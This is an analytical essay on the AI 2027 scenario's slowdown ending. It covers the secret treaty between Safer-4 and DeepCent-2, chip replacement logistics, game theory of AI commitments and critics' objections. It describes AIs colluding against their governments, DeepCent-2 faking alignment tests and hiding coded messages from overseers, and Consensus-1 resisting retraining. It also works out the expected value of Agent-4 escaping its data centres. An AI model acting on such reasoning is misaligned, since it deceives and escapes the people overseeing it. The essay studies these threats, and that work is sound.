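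The AIs might also finish in weeks the design work that Petrie and colleagues expected to take years, but somebody would still have to make the devices and fit them to tens of millions of chips. A president or general secretary who doubted his AI's word in December 2027 could instead have asked for human inspectors, which would have meant opening his most secret laboratories, or for a moratorium, which would have meant shutting them down.

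## January to July 2028: the treaty that two AI systems negotiate

After the December talks fail, OpenBrain spends January developing a new training method and produces Safer-2. DeepCent knows about Agent-4 and suspects that its own model, DeepCent-1, is also misaligned, but it can't slow down without falling further behind. Hundreds of experts in both countries claim to have a quick fix that barely reduces performance. China's leaders give in to wishful thinking and order DeepCent to adopt one that seems sound to everyone present. DeepCent's next model, DeepCent-2, betrays them in July.

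### Safer-3's three strategies

By February OpenBrain is running 400,000 copies of Safer-3 at 75 times human thinking speed. The company's chief executive checks most decisions with it, and the President consults it on foreign policy. When they ask it to help plan a way forward, it describes three strategies:

- The United States could do nothing. If it kept its AIs contained while China let its own improve themselves and put them to work in its army and economy, China would gain an overwhelming advantage.
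- The United States could race until it was strong enough to crush China militarily, or to destroy it from the inside without firing a shot. China might see this coming and start a war, possibly a nuclear one, and is already making vague threats.
- The two countries could make a deal that gave each most of what it wanted, avoided war and left more time to manage the arrival of powerful AI.

Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest that such a deal might slow the spread of AI through society and favour peaceful uses over weapons. It would also give Safer-3 time to proceed cautiously, which Safer-3 thinks could reduce the risk of humans losing control of its successors. The deal resembles the "verified slowdown" that the authors recommended in 2026, as Axios reported.

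After consulting his advisers and the Oversight Committee, the President decides to race. Kokotajlo and Lifland take his slogan, "We win, they lose", from the investor Marc Andreessen. The President expects that, if China fights, the two countries can probably reach a deal before the war goes nuclear.

The President sets aside Safer-3's worry about losing control, though he may not be going against its advice, because AI 2027 doesn't say which strategy it prefers. Having a superhuman adviser is therefore not enough to produce a treaty in February, and something has to change for there to be one by July. DeepCent-1 makes similar arguments to the Chinese government, and both countries start building.

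### The robot build-up and the June summit

Both governments create special economic zones where AI-run factories can expand without the usual red tape. The United States builds about a million cars a month, and the AI Futures Project estimates that converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain, now worth $10 trillion, begins the conversion and projects a million robots a month by mid-year. This pace is about five times that of industrial conversion in the Second World War. Kokotajlo and Lifland defend it by arguing that about a million superintelligences could talk every worker and supplier through each step, but they are very uncertain about it.

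Many of the new machines are drones and missiles, and the Pentagon gets first claim on American production. Each side has to keep up with the other, so each trusts its AIs with more and more. By the summer, both publics fear a war, and both AIs are deeply involved in running their countries' factories, armed forces and diplomacy.

At the June summit, some American delegates wear earpieces connected to Safer-4, and the Chinese use laptops connected to DeepCent-2. Safer-4 strongly suspects that DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be aligned. American diplomats pass on this suspicion and say they can prove it if China gives them access to the model's weights. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse. The Americans then offer tests, designed by Safer-4, that China could run in its own data centres. Chinese officials have older models build and run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans suggest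 that DeepCent-2 sabotaged the tests and ask how long it has effectively been in charge of security at those data centres, but the discussion makes no progress.

The Chinese have good reason to doubt the warning, since a government trying to win the race would want its rival to switch off its best AI, misaligned or not. But they put too much faith in the tests. Suppose they initially see a 50% chance that DeepCent-2 is misaligned, and that a misaligned AI in control of its own data centres could fake a pass 95% of the time. The pass should lower their estimate only to about 49%. A useful test would have to run on machines that DeepCent-2 had never been able to access.

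### What the two AIs offer each other

While the talks continue in July, DeepCent-2 contacts Safer-4 without telling its own makers. It admits that it is completely misaligned. It wants to gather power, compute and the kinds of information that helped it solve tasks during training, forever, and to gradually colonise the stars for resources. It doesn't care about China and would sell out its people "for a song".

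DeepCent-2 has to make this offer without getting caught. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest that it could hide euphemisms and coded phrases in its public writing. Safer-4 would understand them, but the Americans would have to rely on Safer-4's interpretation, which Beijing wouldn't believe. If the White House published the offer, China would probably dismiss it as another American trick.

Safer-4 replies that its own alignment training succeeded. The Americans it serves are not yet very ambitious, it says, but it will one day help them and their allies fill the universe with colonies. The two AIs want different things, which makes a bargain easy. DeepCent-2 has little interest in Earth, so it can give up its claims there at almost no cost. They agree on these terms:

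- Safer-4 gets property rights to most of the resources in space, because it and the United States are more powerful. DeepCent-2 gets the rest.
- Safer-4 can do more or less what it wants on Earth.
- If Safer-4 wants to overthrow the Chinese government and replace it with an American puppet state, DeepCent-2 will agree in return for an extra few percent of the resources.

Kokotajlo and Lifland write that the AIs divide space by something closer to a game-theoretic calculation than a traditional negotiation, but they don't specify the calculation. Relative power alone doesn't determine the division. Gatlen, who wrote a long response to AI 2027, gives illustrative odds for a fight between the two AIs in the race ending. The American AI wins 40% of the time, the Chinese AI wins 10%, and both are destroyed in the other 50%.

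If each AI values resources in proportion to their amount, any split that gives the American AI more than 40% and the Chinese AI more than 10% is better for both than fighting. Dividing space in proportion to their chances of winning a war would give them 80% and 20%. Giving each AI what it could expect from fighting, plus half of the 50 percentage points that peace saves, would give them 65% and 35%. The two rules differ by 15% of all the resources in space.

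Being aligned may also weaken an AI's bargaining position. In the AI Futures Project's later scenario about competing American AIs, two misaligned AIs bargain with Elara-3, a mostly aligned American model. The misaligned AIs get 75% of space in December 2027, although they would probably lose an all-out conflict and had put their chance of taking over the world at only 10% a month earlier. Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and, like the people it represents, prefers a small certain share to a gamble on everything. In the slowdown ending, Safer-4 has the same reasons to avoid war but gets most of space. The greater American advantage may account for this, but the story doesn't explain why DeepCent-2 fails to exploit Safer-4's concern for human life.

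### Consensus-1

The two AIs don't trust each other, so they agree to design a new AI, Consensus-1, whose main purpose is to enforce their treaty. Consensus-1 will put this purpose above any later order and keep to it even if someone tries to retrain it. The two AIs will also design chips that can run only treaty-compliant AI, and both countries will replace their old chips with these.

Consensus-1 addresses the commitment problem in the December talks. In the numerical example, the United States would keep 0.6 by honouring its promise but could later expect 0.7 from war (an 80% chance of winning, minus 0.1 for the losses of war).

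Now suppose that Consensus-1 runs most American chips. A president who wanted to attack China would first have to win a civil war against his own country's machines. If his chance of winning the civil war is q, and losing it leaves him with nothing, breaking the promise is worth

0.8q − 0.1

When q is below 0.875, this is less than the 0.6 he gets by keeping the promise. So more than a one-in-eight chance of losing the civil war makes the American promise believable, even before counting the damage the war would do.

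The later scenario's main author compares Consensus-1 to a government. People who fear that their neighbours will steal from them accept the rule of something stronger than any of them, if they trust it. Voters can replace a government, but the slowdown ending mentions no procedure for amending the treaty, and Consensus-1 would put it above the orders of any future president or Congress. Americans would have no legal way to change the treaty if the AIs made a mistake in its terms, or if they later objected to giving part of space to a misaligned AI.

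AI 2027 is also vague about what else Consensus-1 does. In July the new chips can run only Consensus-1, but in August they can run any treaty-compliant AI. Successors of Safer-4 are still advising the American public in 2029, so the August description fits the rest of the story better.

### The decoy treaty and who knows about it

The AIs also write a public agreement, the decoy treaty, which gives both countries almost everything they want. It needs the same chips and Consensus-1 as the private bargain, so installing them for the public treaty also enforces the private bargain.

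| Who | What they know in July 2028 |
|---|---|
| Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 | Both agreements |
| The White House | Both agreements, from an accurate report by Safer-4 |
| China's leaders | The decoy treaty, which DeepCent-2 presents as a mutually acceptable peace |
| The American and Chinese public | The decoy treaty |

The AI Futures Project doesn't say whether Safer-4 also reports to Oversight Committee members outside the White House. It gives three reasons both governments accept the treaty: the AIs make a compelling case that each side can verify it, people are uneasy about the speed of change, and the public wants a deal.

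The secret terms suggest another reason for the President's change of mind. In February he rejected a compromise because he wanted the United States to win. In July Safer-4 brings him an agreement that looks like a compromise, but it gives his side most of space and could lead to the overthrow of the Chinese government. He can get much of what he hoped to gain by racing, without the war.

The AIs carry out the overthrow around 2030. Large pro-democracy protests break out in China, and the government's AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them. The protests lead to a bloodless, drone-assisted coup and then to elections. The AIs on both sides had been planning this for years. Similar events follow in other countries, which join a world government that is called the United Nations but is obviously under American control. The story doesn't specify whether any American official approved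 the coup, though the White House would have known it was possible if it had received an accurate report of the July bargain.

The treaty is formally an agreement between two states, because both governments consent to it and replace their chips. It also prevents a war that neither population wants. But nobody in the negotiation represents China's interests. DeepCent-2 trades away the Chinese government for a larger share of space, and the mechanism that enforces the treaty protects that share rather than the country. Beijing ends up with the outcome it feared when it asked for a slowdown, an America strong enough in AI to change China's government.

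The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state disown a treaty if another party obtained its consent by corrupting its representative. China would have a good argument under this rule if a court accepted an AI as a representative, but it would first have to discover the betrayal, and by then Consensus-1 would be enforcing the treaty.

Even the American side has limited control. Safer-4 negotiates for colonies that it expects Americans to want one day, although they haven't yet asked for them.

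### The race ending's version

In the race ending, the two countries reach almost the same deal in 2029, when both of their AIs are misaligned. The American AI is Agent-5, which Agent-4 designed to protect Agent-4's interests. In early 2028 DeepCent-2 recognises what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same if it could, and the two AIs agree to support each other against humans.

| | Slowdown ending | Race ending |
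|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2028 | 2029 |
| American AI | Safer-4, aligned | Agent-5, misaligned |
| Chinese AI | DeepCent-2, misaligned | DeepCent-2, misaligned |
| What Consensus-1 is for, officially | Enforcing a peace treaty | The success of America, China and everyone else |
| What Consensus-1 is really for | Enforcing the AIs' private bargain as well | The combined goals of the two misaligned AIs |
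| Who is deceived | The Chinese government and both publics | Both governments and both publics |
| What happens in 2030 | A coup in China and an American-led world government | Consensus-1 kills nearly all humans |

The people involved would have great difficulty telling the two endings' treaties apart when they signed them. In both endings, two superhuman AIs recommend a new AI that both sides can trust, inspectors watch the chips change over, and the threat of war recedes. In the slowdown ending, the White House also receives a private report that America has won. But a misaligned Safer-4 could write a similar report, and the President couldn't check it against DeepCent-2's coded messages.

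Kokotajlo and Lifland borrow the term "Conditioners" from the writer C. S. Lewis for the people or machines whose values shape everyone who comes after them. In the race ending, these are Agent-4 and its Chinese counterparts. In the slowdown ending, they are the Oversight Committee, so even the better ending leaves perhaps ten to twenty people with enormous power.

### What the treaty depends on

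The treaty in its July 2028 form depends on five things being true. The AI Futures Project argues for some of them and largely assumes others.

| Requirement | Argued for or assumed? |
|---|---|
| OpenBrain's AI is aligned | Argued for in detail, though the authors call their technical assumptions optimistic |
| DeepCent's AI is misaligned | Argued for: the company is in a hurry, lacks expertise and can't afford a slower method |
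| The American side is stronger | Argued for: it has five times the compute, and its sabotage slows China by 40% |
| The AIs can bind each other | Argued for, on the assumption that somebody has learned to align superintelligence |
| Leaders follow their AIs' advice | Argued for in Beijing's case, mostly assumed in Washington's |

The case that the Safer models are aligned gets weaker with each generation. Safer-1 and Safer-2 reason in English, so researchers can read their thoughts and change the training until the model has the right goals. Safer-3, which designs Safer-4, has a more efficient design that humans can't read, though Safer-2 can. By April, AIs have written most of the tests and most of the case that Safer-4 is safe, and the alignment team knows that if the case is wrong, they won't find out until it is too late. Some of them beg for more time, but OpenBrain refuses because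 DeepCent is close behind.

In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), the researcher Max Harms approves of keeping the models' reasoning readable and not training that reasoning directly, but he points out that OpenBrain still selects hard for models that seem safe. This is a form of what AI safety researchers call "the most forbidden technique", training an AI against the same signal that people rely on to detect bad behaviour, because the AI may learn to hide the behaviour. If Harms is right, Safer-2 may have passed because it was better at appearing aligned. In that case, misaligned AIs would have negotiated the July treaty, as they do in the race ending.

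DeepCent-2's misalignment is better supported, but not every treaty would need it. In a discussion box in the race ending, the AI Futures Project expects that once people can align superintelligence, "elegant, verifiable, nuanced treaties" will be possible. Two aligned AIs could design Consensus-1 openly, but China would then insist on keeping its government and want its own share of space. The President would be choosing something like the compromise he rejected in February, so DeepCent-2's treachery may be what makes the treaty attractive to Washington.

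AI 2027 attributes Beijing's trust in DeepCent-2 to the AI's superhuman persuasion and months of useful work. In the race ending, it also argues that the plot would work without mind control, even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as an ordinary corporate lobbyist, because many powerful people already want to believe that Agent-5 is trustworthy. The same argument would apply to DeepCent-2, whose advice supports China's hope of staying in the race.

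Washington has to trust Safer-4 much further. The President must believe its account of secret messages from an enemy AI, then let it help design a system that will outrank him. Harms doubts that Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would take misalignment as seriously as leaders do in this ending. He expects them to think about better oversight instead, because they are used to managing people. His doubt applies more to the October 2027 vote than to July 2028. In July, the Americans need to believe only that their rival's AI is misaligned, which suits them, and the plot depends on the scenario's Chinese leader not believing it.

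### Would the AIs cooperate?

Gatlen thinks the pact between Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart is implausible, even though both would gain from it. One difficulty is that if Agent-5 is much more capable, the Chinese AI can't verify whether Agent-5 is building a fair successor or one that secretly serves Agent-5. Economists call this a lemons problem, after the used-car market, where buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones offer less for both. The Chinese AI would demand a larger share to make up for the risk, perhaps more than Agent-5 was willing to give.

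The AIs would also have to solve alignment for the successor and merge their two sets of values. An AI's values are spread through its whole network, and Gatlen estimates about a 90% chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract and transplant its own values accurately. Long preparations would also give human overseers time to become suspicious and other companies time to build something better. Given these obstacles, the AIs might prefer to fight.

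Gatlen suggests a simpler contract, in which the AIs would hold a lottery to decide which of them is deleted. With the odds above, an 80% chance of deleting the Chinese AI and a 20% chance of deleting Agent-5 would double each one's chance of survival. But someone would have to verify the deletion, and Gatlen admits that this has the same trust problem. Gatlen describes the probabilities as intuition and claims only limited knowledge of verifiable contracts.

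By Gatlen's odds, the Chinese AI would get 20% under a contract that both sides kept and 10% by fighting, so it should accept if it thinks Agent-5 is more than 50% likely to keep the contract. If war destroyed both AIs only 10% of the time, the same balance of power would give the Chinese AI an 18% chance of winning, and it would need to be more than 90% sure that Agent-5 would keep the contract. Cooperation between unequal AIs is therefore plausible mainly when war would be ruinous for both, and in July 2028 both countries are full of new weapons.

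Gatlen aimed the objection at the race ending, and only some of it applies to the slowdown ending. Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 don't need to merge their values, because Consensus-1 only has to enforce a list of terms. Human suspicion is a problem only in China, since the White House knows about the bargain. Verification is still a problem, because Safer-4 has more compute behind it and DeepCent-2 must be sure that an AI it designs with Safer-4 has no hidden loyalty to Washington.

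In the race ending, the AI Futures Project partly answers the trust problem. It argues that designing a successor together "eliminates the need for trust or goodwill", because neither side can break the treaty once the successor runs most of its infrastructure. It also argues that such an AI could be built, since anyone who could align a superintelligence to a company's written rules could align it to a treaty. It does not explain how the weaker AI would check the stronger one's work. In the later, more cautious scenario, the AIs are only "fairly certain" that they have built the deal into Consensus-1. The author acknowledges in a note that the deal could also plausibly collapse into war, and chose the version where it largely holds because that was easier to model.

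Harms reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Gatlen. He thinks superintelligences in this position could probably design a successor that divided the resources fairly, and could plausibly help the two countries agree on a treaty in 2028 rather than 2029. But he doubts the people involved. He expects both countries to cheat by doing secret research while appearing to cooperate, and he thinks only a global moratorium is likely to work.

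### Research on commitments between programs

Game theorists have studied a related question for computer programs that can read each other's code. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. In a single round of the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. But a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and betrays it otherwise. If both players submit this program, they cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to a different one.

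Requiring identical programs makes this fragile, because a trivial difference in the code ends the cooperation. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Bárász, Christiano and colleagues replaced the comparison with a proof. Their program cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. They showed that two such programs find the proof and cooperate, even if their code differs.

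These results show that machines could make commitments in a way that people can't, since nobody can read a president's mind. But the programs are short, the game is simple, and each program knows exactly what code the other is running. The treaty is much harder because Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 are enormous neural networks, and DeepCent-2 could show Safer-4 a false copy of itself. Consensus-1 makes the task easier, because each AI has to understand only the new system and its chips, not its rival. The weaker AI could still miss something that the stronger one had hidden in the design.

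AIs might also keep a deal because they depend on each other. In the later scenario, Agent-4 and the Chinese AI run DeepCent's research jointly, and neither can seize power alone, so neither gains by betraying the other as long as they stay dependent. When that scenario's AIs need a lasting deal with the United States, they turn to Consensus-1 again. The scenario's author had tried an ending without Consensus-1, and another in which Consensus-1 protected the interests of many nations, but both ran into problems. He borrowed Consensus-1 from AI 2027 and says he doesn't know whether its return reflects something real or his own lack of imagination.

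## August to October 2028: replacing the chips

Both governments accept the treaty in July 2028, but it binds them only once the chips that run Consensus-1 are installed in their data centres. AI 2027 describes the installation in a few sentences, although the peace depends on it.

In August, chip factories start switching to tamper-evident chips, which show whether anyone has interfered with them and can run only treaty-compliant AI. Each country upgrades its data centres in stages, timed so that both finish together and neither can gain by backing out partway. Inspectors check progress on both sides using standard international methods. The process takes several months, though tensions ease almost at once. By October the new chips are a "significant minority" of the total.

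Kokotajlo and Lifland say in a note that both sides can replace their most important chips first, so a side that backs out would lose a lot even early on. They don't say which chips are most important. The obvious candidates are the ones that run the strongest AIs and the ones that control weapons.

### Why some chips can stay hidden

Three of the four checking methods listed in December 2027 (spying, switching chips off and fitting them with monitoring devices) leave room for secret data centres. The AI Futures Project argues that the July treaty avoids part of this problem because nobody has to find every chip. Once a supermajority of the chips on each side run treaty-bound AIs, those AIs control most of each country's factories, robots and weapons. Either government would then have to win "a tough civil war" at home before it could attack the other.

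The story doesn't define "supermajority". If it means two-thirds, inspectors could cover one in both countries by watching only OpenBrain and DeepCent. American owners hold 70% of the world's compute and OpenBrain holds 50%, so converting OpenBrain would cover just over 70% of the American total. DeepCent uses about three-quarters of China's compute. Ownership is also concentrated in the real industry, where Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

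The argument covers war but not secret research. A hidden data centre couldn't win a civil war, but it could keep developing AI without any rules, and a large enough breakthrough there would make having most of the chips less of an advantage.

It also treats chips as a measure of military strength. That is reasonable for the scenario's robots, which fall back on smaller and weaker onboard AIs when they lose their connection to a data centre. But nuclear missiles don't need AI. A president could still launch them after 99% of American chips had been replaced, so preventing a nuclear attack would still depend on the fear of retaliation.

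Even if each country converts a supermajority of its chips, the United States could keep more unconverted compute than China. The American chips outside OpenBrain make up 20% of the world's compute, twice China's entire stock, and the United States could leave all of them unconverted and still pass the two-thirds mark.

### The weaker side during the changeover

The AI Futures Project gives no chip totals for 2028, but its 2027 figures are enough for a rough example. In those figures, China has about 8 million H100-equivalents, 10% of a world total of about 83 million. After the November sale, OpenBrain has half the world total, about 42 million.

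Suppose both sides replace the same percentage of their chips each month. The old chips, which can still run any AI, then decline like this (in millions of H100-equivalents, all approximate):

| Share replaced on both sides | OpenBrain's old chips | China's old chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42 | 8 |
| 25% | 31 | 6 |
| 50% | 21 | 4 |
| 67% | 14 | 3 |
| 80% | 8 | 2 |
| 90% | 4 | 1 |

China's total stock of old and new chips stays at about 8 million. OpenBrain's old chips alone outnumber that stock until both sides have replaced about 80% of their chips. When new chips make up a two-thirds supermajority on both sides, OpenBrain still has about 14 million unrestricted chips.

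In a footnote on Agent-4's training, Kokotajlo and Lifland give a larger total, 100 million H100-equivalents for "the project" alone. That conflicts with the scenario's other numbers. In *Compute Forecast*, one of the scenario's background papers, Dean (2025) expects 100 million for the entire world at the end of 2027, and 15 to 20 million for the largest AI companies. The larger figure wouldn't change the 80%, which depends only on OpenBrain having five times as much compute as China (1 − 1/5 = 0.8).

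The danger is smaller if Beijing believes that the new American chips would defend China. When 40% of the chips on both sides are new, OpenBrain has 25 million old chips, and the 17 million new American chips and China's 8 million chips also total 25 million. Beyond that point, an attacker using the old chips would be outnumbered. China is therefore safe at 40% if it trusts Consensus-1, but only at 80% if it doesn't. The "significant minority" of chips that are new in October is below half and may be below 40%, so China may still be relying on little more than a promise when Americans vote in November.

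Replacing the same number of chips each month on both sides would be much worse for China, which would finish replacing its 8 million while OpenBrain still had about 33 million old ones. The safest schedule for China would have the United States replace 80% of OpenBrain's chips before China replaces any. This would reduce US security only slightly, because the country's total compute would stay the same and its 33 million new chips would be bound to defend it against China's 8 million old ones. The United States would mainly lose the option of attacking, which a president who chose "We win, they lose" in February might not want to give up.

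AI 2027 requires only that the two sides finish at about the same time, so this schedule would fit the story if China started late and moved quickly. DeepCent-2 has the same reason as Beijing to ask for this schedule, since its share of space is worthless if the Americans back out. Replacing the most important chips first also helps if OpenBrain's most dangerous systems are among the first to change over.

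### How many chips would the factories have to make?

Dean estimates that factories will produce 60 million H100-equivalents in 2027, bringing the world's total to 100 million. His forecast for the end of 2025 was slightly low. He expected a total of 18 million, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million by then. Only 12 to 16 million of those were running, because new chips take time to install. The stock tripled in 2025, which implies that factories made roughly 13 million that year.

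Dean forecasts growth of 2.25x a year up to the end of 2027, while Epoch AI calculates that the total has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022. Epoch expects it to double roughly every nine months, or grow about 2.5x a year, according to a July 2026 *New York Times* report quoted in the chip newsletter *Weekly*.

Fast growth helps the treaty, because most of the world's chips are always new. If every chip made from 1 August 2028 is a treaty chip, all the old ones keep running and the total grows g-fold a year, the treaty chips' share after t years is

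1 − g⁻ᵗ

| Growth in the world's stock | Treaty chips after three months | Time to reach two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 2x a year | 16% | 19 months |
| 2.25x a year | 18% | 16 months |
| 3x a year | 24% | 12 months |

The first row is roughly what Dean's forecast implies for 2028, because he expects a shortage of silicon wafers, the discs chips are made on, to slow production after 2027. If the factories switched over instantly, ordinary production could therefore account for a "significant minority" by the end of October. It couldn't deliver a supermajority in "several months".

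To finish sooner, the two countries would have to make more chips or switch off old ones. At Dean's slower growth rate, the world would have about 160 million H100-equivalents by August 2028, and the two countries would own about 128 million of them. Replacing those in six months would take 21 million a month, about two and a half times normal output, even if other countries got none. Dean estimates that AI chips will use at most about 40% of TSMC's most advanced production lines in 2027. Making two and a half times as many would take all of those lines, leaving none for phone and laptop chips. Suppliers would also have to expand advanced packaging (joining chips and memory into one unit) and high-bandwidth memory, both of which Dean expects to limit production until then.

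Switching off old chips is quicker, but to reach two-thirds by the end of October, the two countries would have to turn off between 84% and 90% of them. That would leave the countries with between a quarter and a third of their compute while AIs are running much of the economy.

### How quickly can a new chip enter production?

Engineers usually need two years or more to take a new AI chip from first plans to mass production. Google was unusually fast with its first AI chip, the TPU, which took about 15 months to reach its data centres in 2015. Once a design is ready, a wafer typically spends three months or more in the factory, and the chips are then packaged, tested and installed. According to Epoch AI, the cloud company CoreWeave told investors in 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year said it had cut this to weeks.

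Output of a new chip also starts small. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 6,000 H100s in the third quarter of 2022, 32,000 in the next quarter and 422,000 in the last quarter of 2023. The H100's successor, the B200, started much faster, with about 200,000 sold in its first quarter, at the end of 2024. At Dean's figure of 2.5 H100s for each B200, that was about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 6% of the world's stock at the time. In the scenario, a chip that nobody had designed before July has to reach something like 15% to 25% of the world's stock in the same length of time.

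China's own factories could not make replacements fast enough. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a data graphic, puts shipments by Huawei, the leading Chinese AI chipmaker, at 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, against Nvidia's 2.96 million. Replacing China's 8 million in six months would take more than 30 times that rate of output from Huawei. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027.

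In practice Taiwan would have to make most of China's treaty chips too. Washington would have to lift the export controls it tightened in December 2027, and Beijing would depend on factories that sell mainly to American companies. Under a rule that no country switches off an old chip until its replacement is working, a delayed shipment would not leave China short of compute.

### What the scenario leaves to superhuman management

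The design work is the most plausible part of replacing the chips. By April 2028 OpenBrain has almost half a million superhuman AI researchers running at 40 times human speed, and designing a chip is mostly mental work and simulation. Dean is more cautious about 2027, when he expects automated chip design to raise the efficiency of the average new chip from 2.2 to only 2.4 times the H100's, partly because companies will use their AIs mainly for other research.

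Kokotajlo and Lifland defend the scenario's manufacturing speed for robot factories but not for chips. They cite a claim by Nvidia's chief executive that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the usual time. They take it "with a massive grain of salt", but argue that superintelligences would manage such projects far better than Musk. Better instructions can make workers on a car assembly line faster, but much of the three months it takes to process a wafer is spent on hundreds of machine steps. AIs could shorten the waiting between steps and spoil fewer wafers, but they would still need more machines to produce two and a half times as many chips.

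Factories could save time by continuing to make existing AI chips and adding a FlexHEG-style enclosure at the packaging stage. This would avoid most of the three-month wait and the slow start of a new design, making the October figure plausible with good planning and fast installation. However, the AI Futures Project describes the factories themselves being converted, and this approach wouldn't increase the total number of chips.

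### How the INF Treaty did it

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is one of the best precedents for this kind of staged, inspected exchange. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in December 1987, and it came into force in June 1988. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

| | INF Treaty | Treaty in the slowdown ending |
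|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Six years, with a break of more than a year | Weeks |
| What the two sides give up | 2,692 missiles | Most of their AI chips |
| Time allowed | 18 months for shorter-range missiles, three years for the rest | Several months |
| Replacements needed | None | A new chip for nearly every old one |
| Inspections | Up to 20 short-notice visits a year at first, plus permanent inspectors at one factory on each side | "Standard international monitoring protocols" |

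INF inspectors spent much of the first three months checking that each side had declared the right number of missiles. They also watched the two countries destroy the missiles, and kept visiting for ten years after the last one was destroyed. In the scenario, a large share of the chips has already been replaced by the end of the first three months.

The INF Treaty also dealt with an unequal starting point. The Soviet Union had more of these missiles and destroyed 1,846, while the United States destroyed 846. The negotiators set an equal ceiling for the halfway stage instead of equal percentage cuts. After 29 months, neither side could have deployed missiles carrying more than 180 warheads. A similar rule for chips might limit each side to 4 million old H100-equivalents by a certain date. To meet that limit, OpenBrain would have to replace about 90% of its stock and China about half. China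 would be much safer under this rule than with equal percentages, and inspectors could check a single number.

The two superpowers could safely take three years because the missiles carried only a few percent of their nuclear warheads. If one side had cheated, the other would still have had thousands of weapons to deter an attack. China would also keep its nuclear weapons during the chip replacement, but American officials in the scenario are already asking in August 2027 whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. If China doubted that its missiles would still deter an attack, it would have more reason to want the Americans to go first and less reason to accept a changeover that took years.

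Once Consensus-1 runs most of the chips, neither government in the scenario could leave the treaty just by giving notice. The INF Treaty allowed either side to leave with six months' notice, and the United States did so in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied.

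## April 2025 to December 2026: how critics and the authors have judged the ending

The AI Futures Project has never offered the slowdown ending as a plan. The ending's closing note concedes that the good outcome depends on luck, virtuous people winning power struggles and optimistic assumptions about alignment. The introduction to AI 2027 says that the scenario is meant to be accurate, not to make recommendations. A footnote adds: "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass!" A commenter called S.K. quoted the footnote in the authors' defence in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, an exchange on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk.

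The clearest power struggle comes in November 2027, when the enlarged Oversight Committee realises how much power it holds and a few members fantasise about taking over the world. A small group of executives and security staff could secretly rewrite the Spec, OpenBrain's written rules for its models, so that the AIs pretended to obey the company and the government while working for the group. The AI Futures Project gives several reasons nobody tries. Some of the people who could do it aren't sociopaths. The sociopaths worry that their allies would back out or that the AIs would betray them, and they don't want to trick the alignment team that is trying to save their lives.

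Virtue is only part of the explanation. Fear also matters, and so does Safer-1's readable reasoning, because an AI that thinks in plain English can't easily hide a secret loyalty. That safeguard weakens as the stakes rise, since humans can't read Safer-3's reasoning directly. The committee also requires its full membership to approve any change to the Spec, and it lets every member read the logs of the others' conversations with the models.

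### April 2025: "wildly optimistic miracles"

In April 2025 MIRI published a response to AI 2027 that gives the views of one researcher, Max Harms, and not of the institute. Harms admires the scenario and calls most of his disagreements quibbles. His best guess is that humans lose control in 2028. He considers the race ending the only realistic path in the scenario, and says the slowdown ending "contains a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". He accepts that the authors didn't mean the slowdown ending to be realistic, but suspects that he finds it even less realistic than they do. He thinks exercises in hope are worthwhile as long as writers label them clearly.

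Harms doesn't number the miracles, but he disputes these steps:

| Step in the slowdown ending | What Harms expects instead |
|---|---|
| OpenBrain isolates Agent-4 and shuts it off | Agent-4 has read AI 2027, foresees the shutdown and escapes from its data centres as a precaution |
| Leaders fear misalignment enough to slow down | Leaders who are used to managing people ask for better oversight |
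| OpenBrain goes back to a weaker model and recovers | A country that rolls back its models gets overtaken |
| Two countries are enough for a deal | If both pause, people who want faster progress take models abroad and start new projects there |
| Both governments keep to the deal | Both carry on with secret research |
| The 2028 election stays fairly free of partisanship | Trump tries for a third term, and the conflict breaks the cooperation |
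| Politics stays stable during the build-up | International tension, fear of oligarchy or claims that owning AI is slavery could upset it |

AI 2027 contains an answer to the objection about escape. Agent-4 stays in its data centres because OpenBrain will keep giving it more responsibility, including the design of its successor, as long as it seems aligned. Harms replies that the slowdown ending is the reason Agent-4 should leave.

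The disagreement depends on how likely Agent-4 thinks a shutdown is. Suppose it puts that chance at p, and that an escaped copy would be worth a fraction v of what it hopes to gain inside the company. Suppose also that trying to escape has a chance e of alerting OpenBrain, which would leave Agent-4 with nothing. Staying is then worth 1 − p, and escaping is worth

(1 − e)(1 − p + pv)

Harms has the stronger argument. If v is one half and p is 10%, escaping is worthwhile only when the risk of alerting OpenBrain is below about 5%. If p is 50%, it is worthwhile at any risk below a third. The higher value of p seems the better guess, because the committee votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other. Agent-4 also runs OpenBrain's network security, so the risk of discovery may be small.

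An escape by Agent-4 would also damage the treaty. Harms expects that countries such as India, Russia and Saudi Arabia would gladly host it in return for its help. The July 2028 bargain includes only two AIs, and neither could make promises on behalf of a third running on another country's servers.

Events in 2026 have supported some of Harms's doubts more than others. He expected that only alignment researchers would care when AI agents tried to escape or lied to their operators, but Congress and California's attorney general cared a good deal about the Hugging Face break-in. The White House, however, left the companies to police themselves, which is consistent with his view of how presidents think.

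His objections to the slowdown ending are mainly about what people would have to do before and after any deal. He doesn't discuss the decoy treaty or the secret bargain behind it.

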